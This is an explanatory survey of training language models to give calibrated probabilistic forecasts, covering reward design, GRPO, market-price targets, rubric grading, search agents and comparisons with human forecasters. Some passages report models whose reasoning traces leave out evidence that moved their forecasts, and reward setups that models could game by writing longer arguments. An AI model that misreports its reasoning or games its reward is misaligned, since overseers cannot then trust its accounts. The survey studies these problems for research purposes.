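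That assumption also conflicts with the standard deviation of 0.46, which measures how much the changes vary overall. If last month's change helps predict the next one, it explains part of that variation, so the standard deviation around the prediction must be less than 0.46. If changes average zero over time and the correlation between one month's change and the next is r, the expected change is 0.28r and the standard deviation around it is 0.46√(1 − r²). The table assumes that changes follow a bell curve.

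| Correlation between successive changes | Expected change | Standard deviation around it | Chance of a shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.14 | 0.40 | 7% |
| 0 | 0 | 0.46 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 21% |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 15% |
| The trained model's assumption | 0.28 | 0.46 | 35% |

Under these assumptions, the chance is at most about 21%, whatever the correlation. Real changes may not follow a bell curve, and news could justify a higher number, but the model described the news as mixed. The untrained model's 0.20 is easier to defend than the trained model's 0.30.

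The study's sample prompt, for the same index a month earlier, gives another reason for doubt. The index fell by 0.26 in October, so the assumption that changes repeat would have predicted another fall in November, but the index rose by 0.28. The model had no access to this reversal, because its input contained only the current and previous months' values.

One example cannot show that the trained model usually reasons badly, and its forecasts were much better on average. But this trace would probably count as showing at least five of the six behaviours, even though it rests on a mistaken assumption. It also shows that "revising an estimate" can mean averaging two incompatible assumptions rather than responding to new evidence.

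### Football and the noise in a single result

In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to estimate the probability that the team with the ball would win a National Football League game in progress. They used the betting market as a reference. Rewarding forecasts with the Brier score on each game's actual result made calibration worse. They attribute this to two separate problems.

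One is noise in the results. As in the earlier GRPO example, each result pushes the model strongly in one direction, and the correct signal is only the small average of these pushes over many results.

Football adds a further difficulty because a game with 150 plays provides 150 training examples that all share one final result. An upset therefore rewards bad forecasts dozens of times. *Exploring the difficulty of estimating win probability* (Brill, Yurko and Wyner, 2025) uses a simulation to show how hard it is to fit accurate win probabilities to such noisy and highly correlated data. The paper studies ordinary statistical models, so the difficulty is not specific to language models.

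The other problem is that when the model reasoned before answering, training on the final probability turned its reasoning into incoherent arguments. Turtel and colleagues found similarly garbled traces in their Polymarket experiment. A plausible explanation is that GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage.

### Past win rates as a target

Singh and colleagues reduced the noise by replacing the game's result with the past win rate of teams in similar situations. If those teams won 70% of the time, the target is 0.7, regardless of who wins this game. They call the reward label-free because it does not use this game's result, though it still depends on the results of earlier games.

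In the earlier GRPO example, the honest forecast of 0.7 had the highest advantage only when averaged over wins and losses. With a quadratic reward and a target of 0.7, each forecast gets its average advantage every time. The ideal policy stays the same, but the model gets the correct signal from each example instead of from an average over many.

A win rate from past games only estimates the true chance of winning. If that chance is 0.7, the estimate's standard error is about 0.046 with 100 independent games and about 0.092 with 25. Narrow categories leave few games in each, but broad ones combine situations with different chances of winning. For example, a trainer who groups games only by score and time remaining would give the same target to a team about to score and a team with the ball near its own goal line.

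With this reward and no written reasoning, the 7-billion-parameter model became as well calibrated as the betting market, and better calibrated than a much more capable model not trained for the task. However, the more capable model and a table-based statistical estimator both matched its Brier score. Only the market scored slightly better, which Singh and colleagues attribute to live information about the game that the other forecasters lacked.

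The language model had therefore learned to do what a table could already do. Xu and colleagues cite a similar result from numerical forecasting, where removing the language model from several systems left accuracy unchanged or improved it. The method is also hard to extend to the questions where language models seem most useful. Thousands of past football games show how often a team that is three points ahead wins, but there is no comparable record for whether two particular countries will sign a ceasefire by February.

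### Keeping the update away from the reasoning

Singh and colleagues dealt with the incoherent prose separately, in two ways. One was to have the model answer without reasoning first. The other was a gradient mask, which lets the model reason but excludes the reasoning from the training update.

Ordinary training adjusts the model by the sum, over all tokens in an answer, of

advantage × gradient of the log probability of the token

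The gradient is the direction in which to change the model's weights to make that token more likely. The mask multiplies each term by 1 if the token belongs to the final forecast and by 0 if it belongs to the reasoning, so a lucky forecast can no longer directly reinforce the argument that came before it. Singh and colleagues report that the masked model's forecasts still followed from its reasoning, whereas after ordinary training they no longer did.

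Masking also prevents the update from rewarding good arguments. A masked model learns which number to give after the kinds of reasoning it already writes. If it tends to be too confident after listing a team's strengths, training can lower the number but does not directly teach it to start listing weaknesses. Masking may also not protect the prose completely, because the same weights produce the reasoning and the forecast, so training the forecast can change the reasoning.

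### Why the two studies disagree

Noisy outcomes cannot be the whole explanation, because the supply-chain model also learned from single outcomes. The model in *Future-as-Label* did too, and Turtel and colleagues reported large improvements in both its accuracy and its calibration. Singh and colleagues' result shows only that training on outcomes can damage reasoning.

Part of the disagreement comes from what the studies measured. Singh and colleagues examined whether the forecast followed from the reasoning, while the supply-chain judge looked for particular behaviours. A trace can contain a base rate and a revised estimate and still end with a number that its arguments do not support. The supply-chain model could in principle have had some of the same problem without the judge detecting it.

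The tasks also differed in how much they rewarded written reasoning. On the supply-chain questions, a short calculation provides most of the improvement from a poor forecast to a good one, so traces that include it should earn more reward and become more common. In football, direct answers were already as calibrated as the market, which suggests that written arguments could do little to improve them. If coherent and incoherent traces lead to equally good forecasts, the reward doesn't favor coherence, and noisy updates can change the prose in any direction.

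The models and training methods differed as well. GPT-OSS-120B has about 17 times as many parameters as the football model. Turtel and colleagues also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. This may have limited the damage. Neither study varied these factors, so their importance is unknown.

### Learning from market prices

Another way to avoid noisy outcomes is to train on the market's probability. In the thesis that tested random outcomes on mathematics problems, Levy also trained models on the 512 most-traded Polymarket questions. A separate model searched the web and summarised the news for each question. The reward was highest when the trained model's forecast matched the market price at the time of the summary.

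Levy scored the forecasts by negative cross-entropy, where higher is better. This is the log score a forecaster would expect if the market price were the true probability.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | −1.66 | −0.42 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | −0.98 | −0.31 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | −1.00 | −0.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not trained for this | −0.62 | – |

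All three small models ended up closer to the market than the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With longer summaries, Claude improved more than the trained models did. Eight of the 1,024 summaries contained the market price or something close to it, but Levy calculates that this could change the gap between two models in the table by at most 0.04.

These scores measure agreement with the market, not accuracy about events. Suppose the market price is 0.6, but the true chance, given the news, is 0.9. A model that reports 0.9 scores −0.98, while one that copies the market scores −0.67, so training would push the better-informed model towards the mistaken market price. A model trained this way can beat the market only by accident, for instance if it learns a general rule from many prices and applies it more consistently than traders do.

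Larger models did not end up closer to the market than smaller ones, which Levy takes as a sign that the short summaries limited what any of them could learn. The models may also have stopped improving partly because they already matched the market closely. Even a perfect copy of the market cannot score zero unless every price is 0 or 1. If every price were 0.91 or 0.09, a perfect copy would score about −0.30, almost the same as the 3-billion-parameter model.

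One of Levy's examples shows how heavily the trained models relied on the summaries. The question was whether a ceasefire between Israel and Iran would break by 11 July 2025. The summary wrongly concluded that the market would resolve to yes, and the model forecast 100%, while the market price was below 1%. A trace that repeated the summary's argument would support this forecast, so agreement between the reasoning and the forecast does not show that the evidence was sound.

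Levy had also tried training on real outcomes, using questions from the forecasting sites Manifold and Metaculus. The models could look up old versions of Wikipedia articles, but they ended up answering 50% to every question. This is reflexive hedging, and always forecasting the base rate would have scored at least as well. Levy blames the noise in single outcomes. GRPO's standard-deviation normalisation, which Levy later regretted using, usually pushes forecasts away from 50%, so it does not obviously explain this result. But once all the sampled answers are 50%, they earn the same reward and the models learn nothing more, which would explain why they stayed there.

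Luck also strongly affected the results of the mathematics experiment. With one set of random outcomes, the model learned almost as well as it did from the true answers, but with another, it did little better than a model rewarded only for correct formatting.

### Does asking for the style improve forecasts?

If base rates and revision caused the supply-chain model's improvement, asking an untrained model to use them should also help. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts on GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and two Claude models, using 100 questions that resolved in December 2024. The control prompt only asked for a probability, and each of the other 37 added or changed an instruction.

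The table shows some of the results. A negative change means a better Brier score than the control, and the last column gives the average distance between the forecasts and 50%.

| Instruction | Change in Brier score | Distance from 50%, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Control | – | 13.4 |
| Say how many of 100 similar cases would happen | −0.014 | 15.2 |
| Start from the historical frequency, then adjust | −0.011 | 15.9 |
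| List reasons for and against | −0.009 | 15.2 |
| Be careful about overconfidence | 0.000 | 13.7 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | 19.9 |
| Propose several answers, evaluate them and choose one | +0.033 | 17.5 |

In the main analysis, which allowed for differences between questions and models, only the two harmful prompts had a statistically significant effect. In a simpler analysis, the two base-rate prompts and a prompt to identify a general principle also had small but significant benefits.

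The Bayesian prompt was an instruction to start from a prior probability and update it with specific information, which is almost the same as starting from a historical frequency and adjusting. Yet the Bayesian prompt made forecasts clearly worse, while the historical-frequency prompt may have made them slightly better. The supply-chain judge would probably have scored both the same on base rates and revision. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models may have imitated Bayesian updating without being able to do it properly. The Bayesian prompt also produced the boldest forecasts, so overconfidence may partly explain why they were worse.

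In a second experiment, the researchers combined the more promising instructions and added prompts from earlier studies and from automatic prompt-writing tools. They also included two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. None of the 18 new prompts significantly improved forecasts in the main analysis. The scratchpad from Halawi and colleagues made almost no difference. A prompt written by superforecasters, which asked for odds under several hypothetical conditions, made forecasts significantly worse (by 0.023).

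These results are evidence against the idea that fox-like phrases improve forecasts by themselves, but they do not rule out an effect of the reasoning behind the phrases. The prompts contained no news articles, so the models had little specific evidence to weigh, and skill could make little difference on some questions, such as whether a French weather station would be warmer in a week. Training can also teach a model which base rate to use, whereas prompting relies on whatever estimate the model already has. A fairer test would give the untrained supply-chain model the 14.9% base rate and a worked calculation, then compare its forecasts with the trained model's.

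### Does the trace determine the forecast?

Researchers can also change a reasoning trace and see whether the answer changes. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) did this at Amazon in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, using three Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice common-sense questions and judged whether messages were safe. The researchers measured a model's confidence by the probability it assigned to the token containing its final answer, not by a number it wrote.

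Researchers took questions that the model had answered with near certainty and replaced its reasoning on each with reasoning from another question that had led to a different answer. The model switched to that answer in 92% to 100% of cases and was still nearly certain. Its final answer almost always repeated the conclusion of whatever reasoning came before it.

The confidence expressed in the trace carries over to the final token. When the researchers sampled 64 traces per question from the untrained models, about 95% or more ended with a confidence above 0.99, whether the answer was right or wrong. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers made the models more accurate, but they stayed overconfident because there were almost no cautious traces to reinforce.

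Their remedy splits training between the reasoning and the answer in nearly the opposite way to the football mask. GRPO trains the reasoning, while a separate objective trains the model, at the answer token, to concentrate probability on one answer after correct reasoning and spread it evenly after incorrect reasoning. On common-sense questions, this reduced the 8-billion-parameter model's ECE from 0.148 to 0.106, while its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 82.4%.

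The finding may not carry over directly to event forecasting. After an argument for 0.6, a model can be almost certain that the next token should be "0.6", whether or not it is overconfident about the event. But if forecasts follow the written reasoning in the same way, a one-sided argument will tend to end in an extreme number, and a trainer who wants cautious forecasts has to change either the argument or how the model turns it into a number.

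Reasoning mattered much less in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, which tested models trained specifically for forecasting with reinforcement learning. The researchers made a 32-billion-parameter forecaster answer without reasoning. On 67% of the test questions, it gave the same answer that it most often gave after reasoning. Its stated confidence was also nearly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across questions. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points and corrected only 4% of the wrong immediate answers.

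The two results are compatible. The model may usually write an argument for the answer it would have given anyway, and then base its forecast on that argument. Replacing the argument would then change the forecast, even though the model's own reasoning rarely changes it and so adds little to its accuracy.

A trace may also leave out evidence that affected the forecast. The same researchers removed news articles one at a time from the prompts of a smaller, 8-billion-parameter forecaster. In 460 cases this moved the forecast by more than five percentage points, and in 107 of them (23%) the reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance. However, the test measured changes in wording, so it could miss one important sentence in a long trace. It also averaged only three answers per prompt, so some of the shifts in the forecast may have been random.

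The model's reasoning was more transparent about planted evidence. The researchers added a misleading article to each of 489 prompts, and in 81% of cases the model changed its forecast and mentioned the article. It adopted the false evidence without mentioning it in only 2.5%. As in Levy's ceasefire example, the reasoning accurately showed where the forecast came from, but the model had accepted the evidence too readily.

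Nobody has run the immediate-answer test on the supply-chain model. If it forecast as well without its calculations, training would have changed its probabilities and its writing style largely independently. The calculations could well matter more for supply-chain questions than for questions about names and places, because a model may need several written steps to turn a threshold and a standard deviation into a probability.

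### Rewarding the steps as well as the result

A trainer can also grade the reasoning directly, so that a bad argument does not earn full credit when the forecast turns out right by luck. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes a rubric that penalises changes in probability unsupported by the evidence. Such a rubric might catch the step in the supply-chain trace where the model averages two incompatible assumptions, if the grader checks the assumptions and not just the wording.

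Whether the model gets one grade or several seems to matter. When the researchers gave one grade to an entire attempt, the model did worse on simulated Polymarket questions after PPO training than before. When they used the same rubric but graded each segment of the work separately, a PPO-trained model did best of the agents they tested. The segmented setup also had its own way of storing evidence and estimates between steps, so the finer grading may not explain the whole difference.

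## Forecasters that weigh scenarios and search for evidence

In most of the experiments so far, the model wrote its reasoning freely and researchers then examined how training had changed that reasoning. Developers can also build part of a reasoning style into the system around the model, by making every forecast combine several scenarios, letting the model search for its own evidence, or having it write down its current estimate before it looks further. Several systems from 2026 combine this approach with training, so telling how much of an improvement comes from the training takes some care.

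### Forecasts as weighted scenarios

Mantic, which builds forecasting systems, described one in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* (March 2026). Mantic used Thinking Machines' training service, so both companies benefit from a good result.

Mantic's search agents first research a question and put a summary into a prompt. GPT-OSS-120B, the open model from the scoring-rule comparison, then describes several scenarios that could lead to the event, and gives each one a weight and a distribution over when the event would happen. A program adds up the weighted distributions and calculates the probability that the event happens before the deadline.

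Suppose the question is whether a company will file for a stock-market listing within 60 days. Each scenario has an average wait of m days before the filing, and the chance of a filing within t days is 1 − e^(−t/m).

| Scenario | Weight | Average wait | Chance within 60 days | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The filing is nearly ready | 0.2 | 30 days | 0.86 | 0.173 |
| Preparations go at a normal pace | 0.5 | 300 days | 0.18 | 0.091 |
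| The company shelves the plan | 0.3 | 3,000 days | 0.02 | 0.006 |

The forecast is the sum of the last column, 0.27. For a deadline of 180 days, the same mixture gives 0.44. When both forecasts come from the same mixture, the later deadline can never get a lower probability, which rules out one kind of incoherent hedging.

The format also makes extreme forecasts harder to reach by accident. With a weight of 0.3 on the shelved plan, the forecast for any near deadline stays close to or below 0.7. But the model sets the weights and can put nearly all the weight on one scenario. The reward doesn't penalize this, because it depends only on the final probability. A single scenario with an average wait of 191 days also gives 0.27 for the 60-day question and earns the same reward, although it gives 0.61 for 180 days. Any preference for several scenarios therefore comes from Mantic's instructions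 and tools, or from better forecasts on average when the model uses several.

### What Mantic's training added

Mantic trained the model on about 10,000 questions with the Brier score as the reward, and left out GRPO's standard-deviation normalisation. Training was less stable with the log score. Mantic suggests that the Brier score is more stable because it is bounded, so single outcomes cause less noise.

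The test used questions from a 2025 tournament for AI forecasters on Metaculus. Each forecast scores 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability given to the actual outcome. A forecast of 50% always scores 0, and being certain and right scores 100. In the previous tournament, 18.8% of similar questions resolved yes, and forecasting that probability every time scores 22.3.

Training raised the model's average score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above that of Gemini 3 Pro, a leading general model at the time. The geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the actual outcomes rose from about 65% to 69%.

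Without the research and the scenario tools, training improved the model's score by only 3 points, leaving it below the untrained model that had both. Mantic concludes that the research and tools helped the model learn as well as giving it a better start. But the experiment removed both at once, so it can't show how much the scenarios contributed. The research may well have provided most of the benefit, since a model without recent news has little evidence to weigh.

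The test may also slightly overstate the trained model's skill. The training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025, a period that includes the test tournament and the months after it. Research for a question from late 2025 could mention events from that spring, and the model might have learned some of them. The general models in the comparison had no such exposure. Mantic does not discuss the overlap in dates, but the effect is probably small because a model learns few facts from one outcome per question.

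Mantic then looked for the best combination of five forecasts from any mix of models. The best combination had two forecasts from the trained model (a 40% weight) and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. A model improves a combination if it is accurate and makes different errors from the others. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 gave similar forecasts, so combining them helped little. Removing Grok 4 lowered the score most, and removing the trained model lowered it second most. Mantic seems to have chosen the combination on the same questions it used for scoring, so the exact weights partly reflect luck.

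A much simpler method also improves forecasts. Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL* trains models with a Brier reward on prediction-market questions, without search or scenarios, and prompts them to output only a number. Training lowered the Brier score of Qwen3.8-27B from 0.200 to 0.171 and that of GLM-5.3 from 0.205 to 0.153, while always giving the base rate scores 0.229. GLM-5.3 wrote only about 100 tokens per forecast. These figures are rough because the validation set had 256 questions, some of them about the same event, and the scores fluctuated during training. But the gains show that a model can benefit from this kind of training without a built-in method of weighing scenarios or much room to write.

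### Training the search as well

Mantic finished gathering evidence before training began, so the model never learned what to look for. Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air to do the research itself. Their system, AlphaBet, can search an archive of news articles, read any article it finds, and run short Python programs to calculate base rates or simulate outcomes. It also decides when to stop researching.

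The training data came from 1,028 Polymarket events. The model forecast each event on 3 to 10 dates before it was settled, for 3,965 forecasting tasks in all. On each date it could see only articles published by then. Each forecast earned a Brier reward based on the eventual outcome.

Ye and colleagues divide the avoidable error in a forecast into an information gap and a reporting gap. The information gap is the expected loss from evidence in the archive that the model did not find. The reporting gap is the expected loss from giving a probability other than the one its evidence justifies.

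For example, suppose the archive contains an important article that the model missed. From what the model has read, the article is equally likely to justify a probability of 0.9 or 0.5. Without it, the right forecast is 0.7, but the model reports 0.6. Under the ordinary Brier score for a yes-or-no question,

- the information gap is 0.2² = 0.04
- the reporting gap is 0.1² = 0.01

The total is 0.05. Calculating the loss directly also gives 0.05, the average of (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09 in one case and (0.5 − 0.6)² = 0.01 in the other.

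Overconfidence and reflexive hedging both add to the reporting gap. A model that reads nothing and always forecasts the base rate has no reporting gap, but a large information gap. Ye and colleagues prove that maximising a strictly proper score is the same as minimising the sum of the two gaps. A higher reward means the sum has shrunk, but one gap may have grown.

The table shows the main results, with Brier scores again summed over all options.

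| Forecaster | Forecast-Dojo: accuracy, Brier | FutureX: accuracy, Brier |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 41.6%, 0.731 | 51.3%, 0.612 |
| GLM-4.5-Air with a forecasting framework, untrained | 45.8%, 0.671 | 51.1%, 0.592 |
| AlphaBet, trained on one date per event | 47.2%, 0.668 | 53.2%, 0.540 |
| AlphaBet, several dates, with a notebook | 49.3%, 0.630 | 55.2%, 0.545 |
| AlphaBet, several dates, no notebook | 50.5%, 0.626 | 57.9%, 0.528 |
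| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 50.0%, 0.624 | 58.9%, 0.497 |

AlphaBet came close to Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger general model, but remained well behind the crowd on Forecast-Dojo. Its average log score there was 0.40 lower than the crowd's on the same dates, which is equivalent to giving the actual outcome about two thirds of the probability that the crowd gave it.

The second row provides a comparison without training. The Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster framework has the model maintain a probability and a summary of the evidence as it works. It achieved more than half of AlphaBet's improvement in Brier score on Forecast-Dojo, but only about a quarter on FutureX. The comparison somewhat favors the framework, because Ye and colleagues averaged its four forecasts before scoring them but scored AlphaBet's forecasts individually.

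### Better reading or better searching?

To separate the two gaps, Ye and colleagues saved the articles that the untrained model and AlphaBet had each found, then asked several models without search access to forecast from each set. Any difference between models reading the same set comes from how they turn evidence into probabilities, while any difference between one model's results on the two sets comes from the articles.

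| Reader | Untrained model's articles | AlphaBet's articles | No articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
| AlphaBet | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.649 | 0.638 | 0.763 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.725 |

Replacing the untrained reader with AlphaBet improved the Brier score by about 0.06 with either set of articles. Replacing the untrained model's articles with AlphaBet's improved it by 0.011 to 0.016, depending on the reader. AlphaBet's articles also helped Claude and GPT-5.6, so the evidence was useful in general, not just to AlphaBet.

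Most of the measured gain therefore came from reporting. More than half of that reporting gain (0.035 of about 0.06) was present even when the models had no articles. Splitting the probability evenly across the options scored 0.771 on these questions. Without articles, the untrained model scored worse, at 0.801, so it favored some options more strongly than was justified. AlphaBet scored 0.765, about the same as an even split. Training therefore probably achieved a good part of the reporting gain by reducing overconfidence. The rest came from better use of the evidence, since the untrained model's articles improved AlphaBet's score by 0.123 but the untrained model's own score by only 0.099.

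Searching still matters, since every reader did much better with articles than without. Training could add little because the untrained model was already good at finding them. The result also depends on the archive, which contained only English-language news. Better searching might help more on questions where the decisive evidence is in a court filing or a foreign-language newspaper.

Together, the better reader and the better articles improved the score by 0.074, from 0.702 to 0.628. The improvement in the full test was larger (0.105), possibly because the swap left out the models' Python calculations and replaced unusable answers with an even split instead of giving them the worst score.

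### Several dates, but little revision

Training on several dates per event worked better than training on one, especially for early forecasts. It improved the Brier score by 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before an event closed, but by only 0.017 for those made in the last three days. Both versions had the same number of training steps, but the version with several dates trained on nearly four times as many different tasks, so greater variety may explain much of its advantage.

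Revising forecasts is one of the marks of fox-like reasoning, but the best version of AlphaBet could not do it, because it started afresh on each date without seeing its earlier forecasts. The version with a notebook, which could revise its forecasts, did slightly worse. Ye and colleagues suggest that this is because the reward for each date was separate, so a note that helped a later forecast earned no reward. Consistency tests can address the separate question of whether models revise their forecasts by the right amount.

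The reward alone also cannot explain AlphaBet's reasoning style, because the prompt describes the desired style in detail. It tells the model to start from a base rate, list the evidence for and against each outcome, consider what would make the forecast wrong, and reason like a superforecaster. It also warns, "Both overconfidence and reflexive hedging cost you." The untrained model worked in the same set-up, so these instructions don't account for the difference in scores. But they could account for AlphaBet's fox-like traces, and Ye and colleagues did not test a plainer prompt.

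### Rewarding the research process

All the rewards in these experiments were based on the outcome. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (November 2026) instead rewards a model for how it researches a question, without using the outcome.

The researchers first examined 150 attempts by leading models at 30 live Polymarket questions. In some attempts, the model overstated the evidence, reasoned illogically or changed a probability without good reason. These attempts predicted the right outcome about as often as those without such errors. The researchers take this as a reason to grade the process, since outcomes alone would not have revealed the errors. But if attempts with errors do just as well, removing the errors may not improve the forecasts. Thirty questions are too few to settle this, and checking only whether forecasts were right would miss errors that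 made them too confident.

Their system gives the model a "fold" tool. When the model finishes a line of research, it writes a summary of its current probabilities and reasons, the evidence and searches so far, and what to look into next. The system then deletes the raw search results, and the model continues from the summary. This makes revising an estimate a routine part of the work.

Another language model, which does not know the outcome, grades each segment between folds on

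- whether the searches look for information that could change the forecast
- whether the sources are reliable and relevant
- whether the reasoning separates facts from assumptions and considers competing scenarios
- whether the probability and any change to it have a defensible basis
- whether the summary is accurate

Each of these has three criteria worth up to two points, and the average becomes a reward between 0 and 1. Serious violations, such as invented facts or an invalid probability, earn −1 regardless of the other grades.

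This reward is not a proper scoring rule. The researchers prove that grading segments gives the same average training signal as the final result, with less noise, but only if each grade equals the expected final reward from that point on. A judge that gives higher grades to long or impressive arguments would violate this condition. Karvetski and colleagues found that human readers had a similar bias toward long rationales.

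The researchers trained Qwen3.6, a 35-billion-parameter model, in stages. They tested it on 126 recent Polymarket questions and 229 questions from ForecastBench, a public comparison of AI and human forecasters.

| Stage | Brier score, Polymarket | Brier score, ForecastBench |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, ordinary search tools | 0.221 | 0.198 |
| Fold tool added | 0.193 | – |
| Fine-tuned on examples of folding | 0.162 | 0.192 |
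| Rubric rewards, GRPO | 0.160 | 0.176 |
| Rubric rewards, PPO | 0.147 | 0.151 |
| Market price | 0.134 | – |

On the Polymarket questions, the fold tool and the examples produced most of the improvement (0.059 of 0.074), and the rubric added the rest. On ForecastBench, nearly all of the improvement came with the rubric. With so few questions, the difference between the two tests could be partly due to chance. The PPO model scored better than much larger models, including GPT-5.5, on both tests, but not better than the market.

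The advantage of grading each segment, described earlier for PPO, almost disappears under GRPO. With GRPO, a single grade for the whole attempt improved the Polymarket score from 0.221 to 0.162, and the score with segment grades was 0.160.

Training with the rubric changed the model's behavior modestly. Folds per question rose from 3.7 to 4.0 under PPO and 4.2 under GRPO, and the model searched slightly less between folds. Its reasoning grew from about 32,700 tokens per question to 38,000 under PPO and 41,200 under GRPO. Again, the model that wrote the most did not forecast best. More frequent folding suggests more frequent review, but a model could fold more often without changing its forecast.

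The PPO model made confident forecasts about as often as the untrained model. It gave one outcome a probability above 0.9 on 21% of the Polymarket questions, and all 26 of these forecasts were right. By comparison, the untrained model was right only 77% of the time when its confidence was above 0.8. But 26 correct forecasts are weak evidence about calibration near certainty. If each had a 95% chance of being right, all 26 would be right about a quarter of the time.

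### Training on events that have not happened yet

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang et al., 2026) avoids the risk of leaked answers by training a model to forecast the next day's events. Every evening, the system writes questions from 72 websites and keeps 500 questions, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall within a certain range. The model must search the web at least once before giving a probability. The following evening, the system looks up the results, calculates the negative Brier score for each saved forecast and updates the model with GRPO.

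The researchers trained three small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, for eight days. They saved a version of each model every day and tested each version on the same 500 new forecasting questions. Accuracy, Brier score and calibration all generally improved from day to day. The trained models also did better on multiple-choice and numerical questions, although they had trained only on yes-or-no ones.

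Han and colleagues don't mention changing GRPO's normalisation step. If they kept it, the better calibration after eight days doesn't contradict the studies in which normalisation ruined calibration, because the damage in those studies grew as training continued.

The models could visit prediction markets and betting sites, so the improvement may come from learning to find the odds and repeat them rather than from better reasoning. The accuracy figure also counts a forecast of exactly 0.5 as a yes, so if most questions resolved no, a model could raise its accuracy by hedging at 0.4 instead of 0.5. The study does not examine the traces or separate better searching from better reporting.

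Live training has practical drawbacks too. The system discarded about 36% of the questions because they had no available result by the following evening. Some of these events had been postponed or cancelled, so the model got less practice with delays, a common reason forecasts fail. A one-day horizon also leaves out most political and economic questions, which would take months to resolve.

### How the best systems compare with people

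By the end of 2026, teams of the best AI forecasters were roughly level with teams of expert humans, although the best individual humans were still ahead. The most recent figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. Metaculus regularly runs tournaments between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. A negative score means the bot team did worse.

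| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The difference in summer 2026 was far from statistically significant (p = 0.94). A few dozen questions are too few to detect a small difference, so this result doesn't prove that the teams are equal. In spring, with 99 questions, the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37.

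Individual professionals did better than individual bots. In summer, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring. Combining forecasts makes up for some of the bots' weaknesses, as it did in Mantic's experiment, but only if the bots are good. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in summer.

Mantic's bot finished fourth among the bots in spring, but 19th when Metaculus ranked bots and professionals together. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held first, fourth and fifth place on 20 August in a separate Metaculus tournament open to everyone, with Mantic's in fifth. These rankings compare whole systems, so they are only indirect evidence about training with scoring rules. The winning bot in spring, for instance, combined several research services with commercial models from OpenAI and others.

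Results on ForecastBench are similar but more disputed. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction platforms. However, the superforecasters had made their forecasts in 2024, and the comparison with newer questions relies on a statistical extrapolation. Good Judgment, the company that employs many superforecasters, objected in *Not So Fast* that a snapshot from 2024 is not a live competitor. The institute says that the extrapolation becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

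Another weakness of the market questions is that forecasters see the market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that as of 11 August none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had demonstrably beaten the price it was shown, after allowing for the number of comparisons. That includes Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median. A system that repeated the price would therefore have been hard to tell apart from the best forecasters on these questions, whatever reasoning it wrote down.

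## Whether forecasts agree with one another

A model usually answers each forecasting question separately, so its answers to related questions can contradict each other. A set of forecasts is coherent if a single assignment of probabilities to all the possible outcomes could produce every one of them. Some rules follow from this:

- The probabilities of an event and its negation sum to 1, and so do those of several outcomes if exactly one of them must occur.
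- A conjunction, such as "the bill passes and the president signs it", cannot be likelier than either of its parts.
- A later deadline cannot lower the chance that an event happens in time.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that models break rules of this kind, often in the same systematic ways as people. More recent models still do. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports that when Qwen3.8-27B wrote probabilities for a statement and its negation, their sum differed from 1 by 0.12. The difference was 0.29 when the researchers instead read the probabilities from the model's first answer token. For Jev, a model that returns probabilities directly, it was 0.06. But when exactly one of three statements had to be true, Jev's probabilities summed to 1.14, the same incoherent hedging as in the earlier election example.

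### Betting against incoherent forecasts

Suppose a forecaster gives a bill a 0.6 chance of passing and a 0.6 chance of not passing, and treats each probability as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if that outcome occurs. A bettor can sell the forecaster both tickets for $1.20. Exactly one will pay, so the forecaster loses 20 cents whatever happens. If the two probabilities summed to less than 1, the bettor would buy both tickets instead.

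A bettor can profit in the same way from the earlier deadline example, where an event had a 0.35 chance by March and a 0.30 chance by June. The bettor sells a March ticket for 35 cents and buys a June ticket for 30. If the event happens by March, the two payouts cancel. If it happens between March and June, the bettor collects an extra $1. The bettor therefore gains at least 5 cents.

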